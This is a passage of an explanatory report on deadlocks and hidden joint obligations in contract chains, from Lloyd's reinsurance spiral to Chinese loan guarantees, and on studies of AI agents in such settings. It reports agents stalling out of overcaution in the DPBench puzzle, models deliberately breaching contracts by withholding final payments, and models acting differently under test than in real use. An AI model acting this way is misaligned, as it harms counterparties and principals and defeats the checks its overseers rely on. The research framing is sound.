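| once the buyer has paid | if the seller promises to ship | Both act, the buyer first | Both |
| if the buyer promises to pay | if the seller promises to ship | Both act, in either order | Both |

An unconditional promise to pay is risky because a dishonest broker could match the buyer with a seller who has promised nothing, and the buyer would still owe the money. Bartoletti, Cimoli and Zunino had such brokers in mind when they asked, in *A Theory of Agreements and Protection* (2013), whether contracts can protect everyone and still lead to action. By their definition, a set of contracts admits an agreement if each party can act so that it either gets what it wants or can blame somebody else for breaking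 a promise.

In a finite exchange where the parties' offers and requests form a circle and every duty arises only after a party has acted, contracts can admit an agreement or protect everyone, but not both. For the exchange to succeed, one party must be the first to hand over everything it offered while still waiting for something in return. A contract that protected that party would have ruled out this step. Bartoletti, Cimoli and Pinna (2012), in *Lending Petri nets and contracts*, liken this result to an older proof that fair exchange is impossible without a trusted third party.

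An exchange that never ends escapes the theorem. If two parties take turns handing over instalments for ever, neither ever finishes giving, so in the model neither can lose. (A real firm would still mind losing the last instalment.)

The same paper proves that agreement and protection can coexist for a wide class of exchanges when parties can act on promises, but the exchanges must meet a condition that is easy to break. Suppose a seller has one bulb, one switch and one cable. It offers the bulb and switch for one payment, the switch and cable for a second, and the bulb and cable for a third. A buyer who makes only the first two payments can claim all three parts. The seller has then handed over the bulb and cable without the payment it wanted for that pair, and no contract in the model can prevent this while still allowing an agreement. Each offer looks fair by itself, so the seller's agent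 would have to check them together.

Protection in this sense also doesn't guarantee that Carl gets the bike. If Bob keeps it, Carl can show that Bob broke a promise, but the theory leaves compensation to a judge outside the model. A firm that acts on a broken promise has a claim against whoever broke it, rather than a loss with no remedy, but that claim is worth little if the other firm is insolvent.

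### Agents that read each other's programs

An agent could check the other agent's program instead of relying on its promises. Suppose the buyer's program runs a copy of the seller's program and pays if the copy ships, while the seller's program runs a copy of the buyer's and ships if the copy pays. The buyer's program then runs the seller's, which runs the buyer's, and so on without end, so neither program ever produces an answer.

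In Caspar Oesterheld's remedy, from *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019), each agent's program has a small probability, say 5%, of cooperating without checking anything. Otherwise it runs the other program and copies the result. When two such programs meet, one of the nested runs eventually cooperates without checking, every run above it copies that result, and both agents cooperate. With a probability of 5%, this takes 20 runs on average. A program that never cooperates can exploit the agent only 5% of the time.

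The trick works less well with three parties. If each program has to check both of the others, every run that doesn't stop at once starts two more. With the same 5% chance of stopping at once, the whole process finishes only about one time in 19. Raising the chance to one half would guarantee that it finishes, but each agent would then act without checking the others half the time. The trick is also hard to use in practice, because few firms would give a trading partner their agent's full instructions, and a language model can behave differently in a test run than in the real deal.

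### Finding a circle that nobody can see

A wait graph has a dot for each party and an arrow from each party to whoever it is waiting for. The arrows run the opposite way to those in the obligation network, from the party that wants something to the party that must act. If every party needs everything it is waiting for, a circle of arrows means deadlock. (An assembler that could take switches from either of two suppliers is stuck only if both of them are.)

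Anyone who can see the whole graph can easily find a circle, but firms usually see only their own part of it. Chandy, Misra and Haas (1983) solved this problem for computers that communicate only by sending messages, and lecture notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, describe the procedure. A stuck party sends a probe, a short message carrying its name, to each party it is waiting for. A receiver that is also stuck passes the probe on to those it is waiting for, and any other receiver ignores it. If a probe comes back to the party that started it, that party is in a circle.

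Suppose the parts maker in the lamp chain won't ship until the assembler pays, the assembler won't pay until the retailer pays a deposit, and the retailer won't pay the deposit until the parts maker has shipped. The retailer's agent sends a probe to the parts maker's agent, which forwards it to the assembler's agent, which forwards it back to the retailer's agent. When the probe comes back after three messages, the retailer knows there is a circle, though no firm has shown anyone its contracts.

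Chandy and Misra's *A Distributed Algorithm for Detecting Resource Deadlocks in Distributed Systems*, a paper on distributed databases, proves that its method finds every real deadlock and reports no false ones, as long as messages arrive correctly and in order. Between firms, the method would also require everyone to answer honestly. A firm may not want to admit that it can't pay until somebody pays it, and a single firm that drops the method's probe messages can hide a circle of waiting firms from everyone else in it.

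Once a deadlock is detected, someone still has to break it. A database can cancel one of the stuck operations and run it again later, but nobody has that power over contracts between independent firms, so the retailer would have to persuade somebody to go first.

### Gridlock in payments

Unconditional debts can produce the same standstill. Suppose three banks in a ring each owe the next one 10, and none has any cash. If the payment system handles payments one at a time and requires the payer to have the money, no payment can go through, a situation called gridlock. But each bank is owed exactly as much as it owes, so settling all three payments simultaneously clears 30 of debt without any cash.

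Full payment and no payment are both possible outcomes here under Eisenberg and Noe's rule for clearing payments. Settling all the debts at once leads to full payment. Lending any one of the banks 10 for a few minutes would do the same, because the money would travel round the ring and come back.

If the debts don't match exactly, one of the banks needs a little cash. Suppose the third bank owes the first only 8, while the other two debts are 10 each. If the first bank adds 2 of its own, all three debts, 28 in total, can settle together. Without that 2, the first bank can't pay in full, however the system arranges the payments.

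This solution depends on the debts being in the same currency, so that they cancel. Deliveries of parts, lamps and transport don't cancel, so someone in the ring has to deliver first.

### Can language models get out of a deadlock?

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) puts language models into a classic deadlock puzzle by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left fork at once, every fork is taken and nobody can eat.

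In DPBench, copies of the same model play all the philosophers. At each step a philosopher can grab the left fork, grab the right fork, put down what it holds, or wait. It sees only the two forks beside it. A run counts as a deadlock if every fork is taken and nobody has two, or if the group hasn't finished its meals after 30 steps.

When all the philosophers moved at the same time without talking, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55%, Grok 4.1 in 70%, Llama 4 Maverick in 77% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. Philosophers that moved at random deadlocked in 13%. With 20 or 30 runs each, the ranking of the models is uncertain, and the gap between GPT-5.2 and random moves may be due to chance. Random moves plausibly did well because five copies of one model tend to reach for the same side at the same moment, and randomness breaks that pattern.

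The researchers then kept Gemini 2.5 Flash and changed the conditions:

| Change | Runs that deadlocked | Meals per step, whole group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds | 5% | 0.53 |
| Instruction to think about what the others will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| Instruction to vary the timing of grabs at random | 0% | 0.28 |
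| Instruction fixing which fork each takes first | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10% | 1.11 |

A single round of messages hardly helped, probably because a philosopher that changed its plan after hearing the others could not tell them before everyone moved. Three rounds gave the philosophers time to settle on different moves but required four to five times as many model calls. The instruction that fixed an order required no extra calls and produced the most meals of any five-philosopher condition. Letting the philosophers remember earlier steps made no detectable difference. Each zero in the table comes from 20 runs, so the true rate could be as high as 16%.

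Stronger models have appeared since, so the exact rates matter less than how much one model's rate shifted when only the rules changed. Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the rules agents operate under deserve at least as much attention as the choice of model.

That conclusion may not fully carry over to contracts, because two firms arguing over who should pay first have a reason to mislead each other. The philosophers had no such reason, so talking worked even though they followed through on their stated plans only 76% of the time during the three-round discussions.

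DPBench also found a kind of standstill that a wait graph might miss. When the philosophers took turns, which should make the puzzle easy, three of the five models never deadlocked, but Claude Opus 4.5 still did in 60% of runs and Grok 4.1 in 25%. Claude chose to wait in about 36% of its moves, against 11% for Gemini, and its runs often hit the time limit without a true circle of waiting. An overly cautious agent can hold up a chain of contracts even when nothing is stopping it from acting.

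### Checking for circles, or ruling them out

A single operator that controls all the agents can check for circles continuously. In *SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), one coordinating language model writes a list of steps for each character in a video game. In some steps, the character waits for a teammate to reach a certain point or for something in the game to change. The software builds a wait graph from the waits between teammates and searches it for circles at every frame. When it finds one, it prompts the coordinator for a new plan.

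That graph omits waits for something in the game to change, because they don't point to a teammate. A graph of contracts can miss waits for the same reason. A promise to pay "when the tracking feed shows delivery" refers to a data feed, although the buyer is waiting for the carrier. Software that looked only for the names of parties would miss a circle of waits that ran through the carrier.

Designers can also rule out deadlock from the beginning. In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026), a person or a planning model writes one workflow for the whole group, covering who sends what to whom and who decides at each fork. The researchers' software, ZipperGen, then derives a separate program for each agent. Every message one program sends has a matching receiving step in another, and whichever agent makes a decision tells the others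 what it decided. The researchers prove that programs derived this way cannot deadlock, and the proof assistant Lean has checked their proofs.

The guarantee covers only the flow of messages, not their content, so a language model inside the workflow can still make a bad decision or approve a delivery that never arrived. The first-mover problem also remains, because anyone who writes "the buyer pays, then the seller ships" avoids deadlock by making the buyer take the risk.

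Both methods are harder to use across independent firms. SyncPlan needs a coordinator that sees every wait and can rewrite everyone's plans. ZipperGen needs one author for the whole workflow, and every firm must run the program it receives and reveal decisions it might prefer to keep private. But firms contract in pairs, at different times, and often without knowing what the other side has signed elsewhere. An online marketplace could impose a common workflow on its members, but not on the suppliers they deal with outside it.

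Firms might be able to share a plan without showing each other every detail. *Lending Petri nets and contracts* proves that if a plan can always reach a successful end, each party can work out its own part separately and the whole will still be able to finish. Each party has to check its version against its share of the plan. Someone must still draw up the plan and get everyone to accept it, which may be harder than the mathematics.

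### Four ways to break the wait

**Escrow** means that a third party holds what both sides have promised. In an example from *Contracts in distributed systems*, the seller ships to the escrow service and the buyer pays it, in either order. The service passes on the goods and the money only once it has both. Neither side has to trust the other, but both have to trust the service (or, if it runs as code, the proof that the code is correct). Escrow also ties up money, so if the retailer's payment is held until the lamps arrive, the assembler can't use it to buy parts. Escrow doesn't help the three banks, because they have nothing to deposit.

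**Simultaneous exchange** avoids both the wait and the risk of going first. It suits payments and digital assets, where one system can record both transfers in a single step. Goods and services take time to deliver, so one party usually has to start before the other has finished.

**A fixed order** is the simplest remedy, as it was in DPBench. Whoever goes first risks a loss if the others don't follow through, so it makes sense to start with the party that can best absorb one, or to split the deal into instalments so that less is at stake at each step.

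**A time limit** guarantees that the waiting ends, but it can end in a lost trade or a default. If a promise is conditional and its condition hasn't been met by the deadline, the promise expires and the trade is lost, but nobody is in default. If a debt is unconditional, failing to pay by the deadline is a default. If the three banks' debts fall due at five o'clock and gridlock lasts until six, all three default even though they could all have paid each other, and the defaults can spread to their other creditors.

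The assembler in the lamp chain faces both kinds of deadline if its promise to deliver lamps to the retailer by Friday is unconditional but its supplier's promise to it is conditional. A circle of conditional promises further up the chain can then cause the supplier's promise to expire without a breach, leaving the assembler as the only firm in default. Deadlines also have to come in the right order. If parts can arrive as late as Friday evening but the lamps are due at noon that day, the assembler can miss its deadline even though everyone else has met theirs.

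## How do parties come to owe what none of them agreed to?

Several contracts can combine into an unagreed joint obligation, a total burden that no party knowingly accepted, even though each party signed its own contract and may be legally bound by it. The assembler that misses its Friday deadline is a different case, because it promised to deliver by Friday.

Parties can come to owe what none of them agreed to when insurers insure each other in a circle, firms guarantee each other's loans, a clause ties one debt to another, or several agents of one firm promise the same goods. It can also happen when parties forget a conditional duty while amending a contract. The evidence comes from insurers, banks and borrowers. No study has yet observed any of these problems among AI agents, so everything below about what agents would change is inference.

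### Insurers that insure each other

Insurers buy their own insurance, called reinsurance. In an excess-of-loss contract, the buyer bears the first part of a loss and the reinsurer pays the rest, up to a limit. The reinsurer may then buy the same kind of cover from someone else.

Suppose insurers X and Y each reinsure the other for up to 300 above the first 10. Each expects to bear 10 if disaster strikes. X then suffers a loss of 100:

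| Claim | Amount | What the payer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss, paid by X | 100 | 10 |
| X claims from Y | 90 | 10 |
| Y claims from X | 80 | 0 |
| X claims from Y | 80 | 0 |
| Y claims from X | 80 | 0 |
| X claims from Y | 80 | 0 |
| Y claims from X | 80 | 30, because X has only 50 of cover left |
| X claims from Y | 50 | 0 |
| Y claims from X | 50 | 50, because X has no cover left |

All the claims stem from one event, so each insurer bears its first 10 only once and passes on everything after that. The claims add up to 690, including the original loss. X bears 90 and Y bears 10. Without reinsurance, X would have borne 100, so the reinsurance has moved 10 from X to Y.

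Buying more cover would not have helped. If each had bought 3,000, the claims would have totaled 6,090 and the split would still have been 90 and 10. The two insurers had planned to bear only 20 between them, and they could not remove the other 80 by trading with each other.

A small increase in the loss can also cause a large jump in claims. A loss of 20 produces 30 of claims, and each insurer bears the 10 it expected. A loss of 21 leaves 1 that neither planned to keep, and they pass it back and forth until X's cover runs out, by which time the claims total 611. Bain's working paper *Insurance Spirals and the Lloyd's Market* finds the same kind of jump in a model with 200 insurers and some outside reinsurance, where an insured loss of $300 million generates $600 million of claims and a loss of $301 million generates just over $1.3 billion.

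The London market of the 1980s worked like this on a large scale. At its centre was Lloyd's, a marketplace whose members, called Names, backed insurance with their personal wealth through groups called syndicates, with unlimited liability. *The London Market Excess of Loss Spiral* (Bell, 2014) describes how new money fed the circle of reinsurance that became known as the spiral. Lloyd's had lowered the wealth it required of members, and the number of Names rose from 6,001 in 1970 to 34,218 in 1989.

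With so much money available, reinsurance became cheap. Underwriters, who decide which risks to insure, took on more catastrophe risk because they were confident they could reinsure it. But they bought that reinsurance mostly from other London underwriters, who needed reinsurance too. Between 1983 and 1988, Lloyd's income from excess-of-loss premiums tripled, while its total premiums rose by 61%. The middle of the decade had few major disasters that could have exposed the problem.

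On 6 July 1988, an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 men. The direct insured loss was about $1.5 billion. Symons and Tosh, in *Oil on troubled waters*, report that it grew to an estimated $15 billion in the market where reinsurers buy their own reinsurance. According to Bell, insurers made 43,000 claims on 11,500 policies.

The $15 billion, like the 690 in the example, counts the same money many times. However often insurers pass a loss around, the amounts they finally bear add up to the original loss, a principle Stanard and Wacek call "conservation of net losses" in *The Spiral in the Catastrophe Retrocession Market*.

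The repeated claims still did damage. New rules at Lloyd's required syndicates to pay claims within seven days, but collecting from their own reinsurers normally took about 28. Some syndicates had to borrow, and others ran out of money. The loss also fell on whoever ran out of cover first, although reinsurance is meant to spread losses widely. More catastrophes followed, and Lloyd's lost about £8 billion from 1988 to 1992. Asbestos and pollution claims were the other major cause of those losses.

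The reinsurers would have borne much less if even a small share of each claim had gone to outsiders. In one of Stanard and Wacek's examples, a group of reinsurers faces a loss of $1,000, bears the first $100 and keeps 1% of every later claim. If the reinsurers pass everything else around among themselves, they eventually bear the full $1,000, after about $90,000 of claims. If outsiders take about 2% of the claims each time round, the group bears only $400, provided its cover doesn't run out first. Outsiders bear the rest because they take their small share dozens of times. In London, very little of the loss reached outsiders. Bell recounts that in a later court case on the spiral, an expert modelled 95% of the layers of reinsurance as staying entirely inside it.

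Most of the contracts looked reasonable one at a time. An insurer that fears a catastrophe ought to buy reinsurance, and selling cover against only the very largest losses is normally low-risk. But in a spiral, a fairly modest loss can reach the highest layer of cover. Bain (1999), in *Insurance Spirals and the London Market*, explains that if claims pass upwards in full, that layer should cost as much as the ones below it. London underwriters sold it for much less. Some of those who understood this took on the lower layers at a good price, reinsured themselves with the underpriced upper layers, and made a profit at little or no risk.

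It is hard to say how many people understood the spiral. Stanard and Wacek wrote that London had understood it fairly well for several years. Bell dates general awareness to 1988 or 1989, and Bain quotes evidence that even underwriters in the business did not fully grasp its effect. These accounts are compatible, since an underwriter could know that the spiral existed but be unable to measure their own exposure to it. The contracts covered whole portfolios, so nobody could tell from the paperwork whether a new contract contained a risk they had already insured. Some major reinsurers protected themselves anyway by refusing, as a general policy, to reinsure other reinsurers' excess-of-loss business.

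Agents might create such circles outside insurance. Any firm that promises to cover another's losses, such as the cost of late deliveries, could have its agent pass part of that risk on, and the risk could come back to the firm. Agents could also settle claims in minutes, which would make the cash problem worse if a firm had to pay before it could collect. But software could give each risk a label that followed it from contract to contract. An agent could then recognise a risk its principal had already covered, which London's underwriters could not do.

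### Firms that guarantee each other's loans

A guarantor promises to repay a loan if the borrower doesn't. In the notation for commitments, this is C(guarantor, bank, *borrower defaults*, *loan repaid*). Two firms that each need a loan can guarantee each other.

Suppose two firms guarantee each other's loans, and each has assets worth 80 and owes a different bank 60. Each bank counts the firms' combined assets of 160 as backing for its own loan of 60, although those assets have to support both loans, which total 120. If the first firm's assets fall to 30, its bank collects that 30 and asks the second firm for the missing 30. The second firm has only 20 to spare after its own loan, so it defaults too. The banks lose a total of 10, rather than the 30 that one of them would have lost without the guarantees, but both firms fail instead of one.

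Firms in China used such guarantees widely. Jian and Xu (2011) found in *Determinants of the guarantee circles* that 552 of the 1,103 listed firms in their sample for 2004 were giving or receiving guarantees. For 53 of them, the guarantees exceeded the firm's equity. In an extreme case, Guangdong Sunrise Holdings had guarantee liabilities of more than 1.8 billion yuan and total assets of 298 million.

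Firms had good reasons to guarantee each other's loans. Banks wanted security, and many smaller firms had no property to offer. *Risk Contagion along Loan Guarantee Chain*, a 2018 working paper, adds that Chinese rules discouraged companies from lending to each other directly, that guarantors earned a fee of about 4% of the loan, and that a guarantee did not count as debt on the guarantor's balance sheet. According to Jian and Xu, a firm that had received a guarantee was also expected to give one in return, so it might do so without properly assessing the risk.

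The largest study, *Evolution of the Chinese guarantee network under financial crisis and stimulus program* (Wang, Zhang and Yang, 2020), used records from 19 banks that made nearly 80% of China's loans. The records covered about 100,000 borrowing firms and 300,000 guarantees between 2007 and early 2012. After the government launched a 4 trillion yuan stimulus programme in late 2008, banks lent more freely and mutual guarantees multiplied, mainly among firms with few assets.

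Wang and colleagues then used the firms' real balance sheets to simulate what would happen in each month's network if 5% of the firms failed at random. In these simulations, more of the other firms failed too in the months when mutual guarantees were more common, with a correlation of 0.83. So much else changed during the stimulus that the correlation can't show how much of the fragility came from the guarantees. About 70% of the firms with the new mutual guarantees were outside the network's largest cluster, so many of them could have caused only a partner or a few neighbours to fail.

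Real failures did spread, however. South China Morning Post's *Loan guarantees fan new default risks in Hangzhou* describes a polyester yarn producer that went into liquidation after another textile firm defaulted on debts the producer had guaranteed. Its collapse affected five more textile firms, and 3 billion yuan of bank loans were at risk in total. The effect on listed companies was usually milder. *Risk Contagion along Loan Guarantee Chain* examined cases in which banks sued listed guarantors, and found that the guarantors' shares lost about 2.3% over the 11 days around the announcement. Banks often later lent these guarantors more money, which helped them recover.

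A guarantor knew its own promises but not necessarily those of the firm it was guaranteeing. Banks were not much better informed, because news of a default at one bank might not reach the others, as Jian and Xu note. The regulator was in the best position to notice the guarantee chains, since it held the records from which Wang and colleagues later reconstructed the network. It warned banks in July 2014 that the chains could set off regional financial crises, but the trouble in Zhejiang, the province that includes Hangzhou, had started a few years earlier.

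An agent instructed to find its principal a cheap loan could arrange an exchange of guarantees in minutes, and it would have little reason to consider how the exchange affected others. It could also ask a proposed guarantor's agent to list every guarantee the firm had already given. This check would be easy and useful, but the guarantor would have a motive to leave some guarantees out.

### One breach that makes every debt due

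A cross-default clause lets a lender treat a borrower's default under another contract as a default under its own. Suppose the assembler owes five lenders 100 each, repayable over the next ten years, and has 60 in cash. It sends its annual accounts to one lender a week late, and their contract lets that lender demand its 100 back. If the other four contracts have cross-default clauses, all five lenders can demand repayment, and the assembler may have to repay 500 at once. It hasn't missed a payment, and four of the lenders have received everything they were promised.

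Something similar happened to Windstream, an American telecommunications company. In 2015, it moved part of its network into a separate company and leased it back. The investment fund Aurelius later bought some of Windstream's bonds, along with credit default swaps, which pay out if a company defaults. As Schiller and Berro (2019) recount in *Court Rejects Windstream's Defenses and Awards Aurelius $310.5 Million*, Aurelius then declared that the 2015 deal had broken the terms of the bonds, and a judge agreed on 15 February 2019.

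The sum awarded was about an eighteenth of Windstream's total debt of $5.6 billion. But the ruling also established a default, which triggered clauses in the company's other loans and bonds. Windstream's chief executive described the result to the bankruptcy court in *Declaration of Tony Thomas* (2019). The company had only about $6 million in cash, because it normally used spare cash to pay down a credit line and borrowed again as needed. The default cut off the roughly $450 million it could still borrow on that line, and the company filed for bankruptcy ten days after the ruling.

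This is the company's own account, and a business with less debt might have survived the ruling. The 2015 deal was also a large transaction, not a clerical error. Still, the sequence shows how a cross-default clause can do harm both by making old debts due and by stopping new credit just when the borrower needs it.

Lenders want the clause because, without it, one might have to wait while another, with an earlier right to demand repayment, took whatever the borrower had left. The law firm Curtis advises borrowers to negotiate a minimum amount, so that a technical breach of a small contract doesn't trigger defaults on the rest. That would protect the assembler if the other four lenders had agreed to ignore defaults on debts below, say, 150. It would probably not have protected Windstream, because the first debt alone exceeded $300 million. Some clauses apply only if the first lender demands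 early repayment. Windstream's other bonds had this version, but Aurelius had already made the demand.

The borrower is well placed to notice this problem in advance, since it has signed every contract and can look for the clauses, but it is harder to predict what will trigger them. Windstream believed that its deal was allowed, and most holders of its unsecured bonds had agreed to waive any breach. Windstream (2019) also accused Aurelius of manipulating the market to profit from its swaps. But one creditor that wanted to enforce the terms was enough to trigger the clauses, whatever its motives.

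Agents could spread cross-default clauses by using standard contracts. If a firm's agents sign a thousand small contracts on the same terms, and those terms include cross-default with no minimum amount, one missed payment could put the firm in default on all of them, even if an agent's wallet was just empty. Human lenders often overlook a minor missed payment or phone the borrower first. An agent might do neither unless its principal had told it to. But agents could also search all of a firm's existing contracts for these clauses before signing another, a tedious job that people tend to skip.

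### Several agents that promise the same stock

A parts maker has 100 switches and three sales agents. Each agent deals with a different customer who is bidding for a building project, and promises 60 switches if that customer wins. Each customer has an even chance of winning, independent of the others. Average demand is therefore 90 switches, which is less than the stock, but the parts maker runs short whenever two or more customers win, which happens half the time.

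| Customers who win | Chance | Switches owed | Shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 8 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 3 in 8 | 60 | 0 |
| Two | 3 in 8 | 120 | 20 |
| Three | 1 in 8 | 180 | 80 |

Each promise is sensible on its own, because 60 is less than 100. No agent has lied or exceeded its instructions. The parts maker owes all the promised switches, because under the rules described earlier an agent's deal binds the firm that uses it.

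The risk of a shortage depends heavily on how the customers' chances of winning are related. If all three were bidding for the same project, only one could win, and 100 switches would be more than enough. If one government budget decided all three projects, the customers would win or lose together, and the parts maker would still run short half the time, but always by 80 switches. Splitting the same total into ten independent promises of 18 would lower the chance of a shortage to about 38%.

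Agents could prevent shortages by setting switches aside whenever they make a promise. The first agent would reserve 60, and the others would see only 40 left and have to refuse. But this wastes stock, because half the time the first agent's customer loses and nobody takes the reserved switches.

| Agents allowed to promise 60 | Switches delivered on average | Chance of a shortage | Largest shortage |
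|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30 | None | 0 |
| Two | 55 | 1 in 4 | 20 |
| Three | 72.5 | 1 in 2 | 80 |

A firm might reasonably choose any of these rows, depending on what a broken promise costs and whether it can buy more switches at short notice. Airlines make a similar choice when they overbook flights. The problem here is that the three agents each decided about their own customer, and together they put the firm in the bottom row without anyone choosing it.

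The closest parallel in the literature on the London spiral is Bain's footnote on insurers that handled direct insurance and reinsurance in separate departments. Such an insurer could take on the same catastrophe risk through both departments, and Bain notes that avoiding this required very effective management controls.

None of the customers knows what the others have been promised, so only the parts maker can see the problem. It made all three promises and can add them up without anyone's permission. This burden is therefore the easiest of these to prevent, provided somebody keeps a single record of the promises. Many firms may not have such a record for their agents, since few firms connect their agents at all.

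Sales staff can make the same mistake, but they make fewer promises in a day and may hear about each other's deals. Agents that work separately could commit the same switches many times before anyone looked. A shared record would fix this only if each agent checked the stock and recorded its promise in one step. If three agents check at the same time and record their promises afterwards, all three will see 100 switches free.

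## How do AI agents act when others may default?

The models of contagion described earlier assume that each party pays what it can and otherwise does nothing. But creditors who fear a default often act before it happens. In March 2023, depositors at Silicon Valley Bank asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in a single day, which helped bring the bank down. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) start from that example in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* and ask whether language models would do the same.

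### Leaving before the others do

Their simulations, called FRAIL, put seven models into three settings. In each run, copies of one model play every role, without instructions to cause trouble.

- **Bank run.** Over 12 rounds, 15 depositors decide whether to withdraw. A deposit of 1 pays 1.114 at the end if the bank survives. The bank has little cash, so it meets most withdrawals by selling long-term assets at a discount.
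- **Debt rollover.** Eight lenders have each lent 1 to the same borrower, and the loans fall due two at a time. A lender can demand repayment or renew for another round. The borrower's own assets start to pay out only in the fourth of seven rounds.
- **Crowdfunding.** Each of 15 backers can pledge 1 to a project that needs 14 by a deadline. Pledged money earns no interest, but backers get it back if the project never launches.

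When the agents could not make promises to each other, the bank failed in 77% of runs and the borrower in 83%. Both could have paid everyone in full if nobody had left early. Only 23% of the crowdfunding projects failed to launch, probably because a backer who hesitates doesn't destroy anything.

In the paper's setup, the bank survives until depositors have withdrawn about 8.5 of their 15. If it fails just past that point, those who stayed get back about 0.84 each. A depositor who could take 1 now, or wait and get 1.114 if the bank survives, should stay only if the bank has at least a 59% chance of surviving. The borrower is far more fragile. If the first two lenders both demand their money, it must sell so many assets at 70% of their value that it cannot quite repay the other six. Of the 29 borrowers that failed, 26 did so before their first assets matured.

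Four of the seven models lost the bank in every run. DeepSeek's model kept the bank alive in all five of its runs but lost the borrower in all five, so a model's record in one setting is a poor guide to its record in another.

Agents report a probability of withdrawing and software draws the outcome, which probably makes runs more likely. A depositor who reported 7% in every round would have a 58% chance of leaving within 12 rounds, and if all 15 depositors reported 7%, the bank would on average lose enough to fail. An agent that had to answer yes or no might have stayed throughout. Still, the average reported probability rose towards 53% as the runs went on, which looks like real alarm.

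### What early commitments changed

Fu and colleagues then gave the agents three ways to commit themselves to staying (or, in crowdfunding, to pledging). With paid commitments, the bank, borrower or project founder offers money for a binding promise and pays it only if the venture succeeds. With agreements, the same player asks for a promise without paying for it, and signers can leave after giving one round's notice. With coalitions, the participants organise themselves. Members can vote to tell outsiders how much the group has committed, and anyone who leaves must give notice and can't return.

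The table shows the share of runs that failed, out of 35 in each case.

| | Bank run | Debt rollover | Crowdfunding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitments | 77% | 83% | 23% |
| Paid commitments | 46% | 49% | 3% |
| Agreements | 29% | 37% | 14% |
| Coalitions | 26% | 43% | 14% |

A bank that offers to pay for promises takes on more debt, which brings it closer to insolvency. Banks therefore made few offers, and depositors committed less money than they did for free under the other two arrangements. In crowdfunding, almost every project launched with payment, including all five of Claude Sonnet 5's, which never launched without it. But those projects launched no sooner than projects without commitments. Coalitions usually launched theirs in the first or second round, which saved backers interest and led to higher total payoffs.

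Agreements did best in debt rollover, plausibly because the borrower can directly approach the lenders whose loans are about to fall due, while a coalition has to form on its own. But these rankings are fragile. Coalitions beat agreements in the bank run by only one trial out of 35, and all nine coalition failures came from the two GPT models. The gap between some form of commitment and none is much larger, and it persisted when Fu and colleagues tested four of the models under better and worse financial conditions.

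In all three settings, runs succeeded more often when participants committed money early. When they had committed more than 45% of the money within three rounds, 82% of runs succeeded, compared with 37% when they had committed 10% or less. Fu and colleagues argue that early commitments reassure everyone else. For instance, one uncommitted Claude depositor cited the committed total as evidence of stability and put its chance of withdrawing at 5%.

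However, part of this effect comes directly from the locked deposits. Once depositors have locked in about 43% of deposits (6.5 of 15), the bank survives even if everybody else withdraws, as long as it has promised no extra payments and the committed depositors stay. Commitments above 45% would therefore usually save the bank even if they reassured nobody. Reassurance did play some role, since depositors outside the coalitions reported a withdrawal probability of around 20%, compared with 53% in runs without commitments. But at 20% a round, nearly all of them would leave within 12 rounds, so the locked deposits must have caused much of the effect.

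### Fear that crosses between banks

A run can also spread between banks that owe each other nothing. In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, Rajan and Ruaño (2026) simulated three banks based on Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and a healthier regional bank, with 50 depositors each. The language model GPT-4.1 mini decided whether each depositor withdrew and what they posted online. Depositors saw their bank's finances, the previous round's withdrawals and their contacts' posts. Some had accounts at more than one bank.

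Rajan and Ruaño first compared the model with people in a laboratory experiment. Those people had chosen between a fragile bank with a high return and a safer one with a lower return, and then decided whether to withdraw early. Like them, the model moved towards the safer bank as the fragile one became riskier and withdrew early mainly when the risk was high. Its choices varied less than theirs.

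In the main simulation, Silicon Valley Bank failed, First Republic failed after losing 40% of its deposits, and the regional bank lost 6% and survived. The order matches what happened in 2023, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers scripted part of Silicon Valley Bank's decline, the language-model result comes from a single run, and the prompt told depositors that they were more likely to withdraw if many others had.

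The tests of how the panic spread are more informative. With 20 runs of each version, First Republic failed in 5% of runs when depositors could influence each other only through social contacts, and in 20% when the banks were linked only by shared depositors. With both channels open, it failed in 65%, and in 85% when bad news about one bank also hurt confidence in the other. Replacing the language model with a simple formula produced similar patterns, so the connections between depositors seem to matter more than the model's reasoning. Agents might likewise abandon a healthy supplier because they had all read about a failing one.

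### Promises that agents can break

The software in FRAIL enforces every commitment, so no agent can break one. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested contracts with the same property on six models, in four games where selfish choices leave everyone worse off. In one of these, the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both act selfishly, but if only one is selfish, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing. If they sign a contract under which a selfish player pays 2 to a cooperative one, exploiting a cooperative partner earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the other player does.

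Nearly all the models acted selfishly when they had no contract. In the contract version, the players each proposed terms, voted, and then decided whether to accept the winning proposal. Average payoffs rose from 7% to 80% of the way between universal selfishness and full cooperation. Payoffs reached about 70% when players could delegate their choices to a mediator, and about 59% when they repeated the game with the same partner.

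Agents behave quite differently when nothing enforces the contract. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had models negotiate and carry out a catering contract over 11 weeks, during which prices changed and ingredients spoiled. To study how models carry out a contract separately from how they negotiate it, they also gave Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol ready-made contracts. The other party was a program that kept its side of the deal for as long as the model did.

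The models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. The rate was highest for GPT-5.6 Sol as a customer, typically because it withheld the last payment once it had all the food. In one game, a Claude Opus 5 supplier stopped delivering once the remaining payments no longer covered its costs. The models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones. A preliminary analysis of their reasoning classed 94% of customers' breaches and 56% of suppliers' as deliberate.

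These agents had instructions to maximise their own gain. When the researchers told them not to break a contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, the breach rate fell to between 3% and 13%. A principal can therefore get an agent to keep most of its promises by asking, but may earn less as a result, since suppliers in particular then earned much less.

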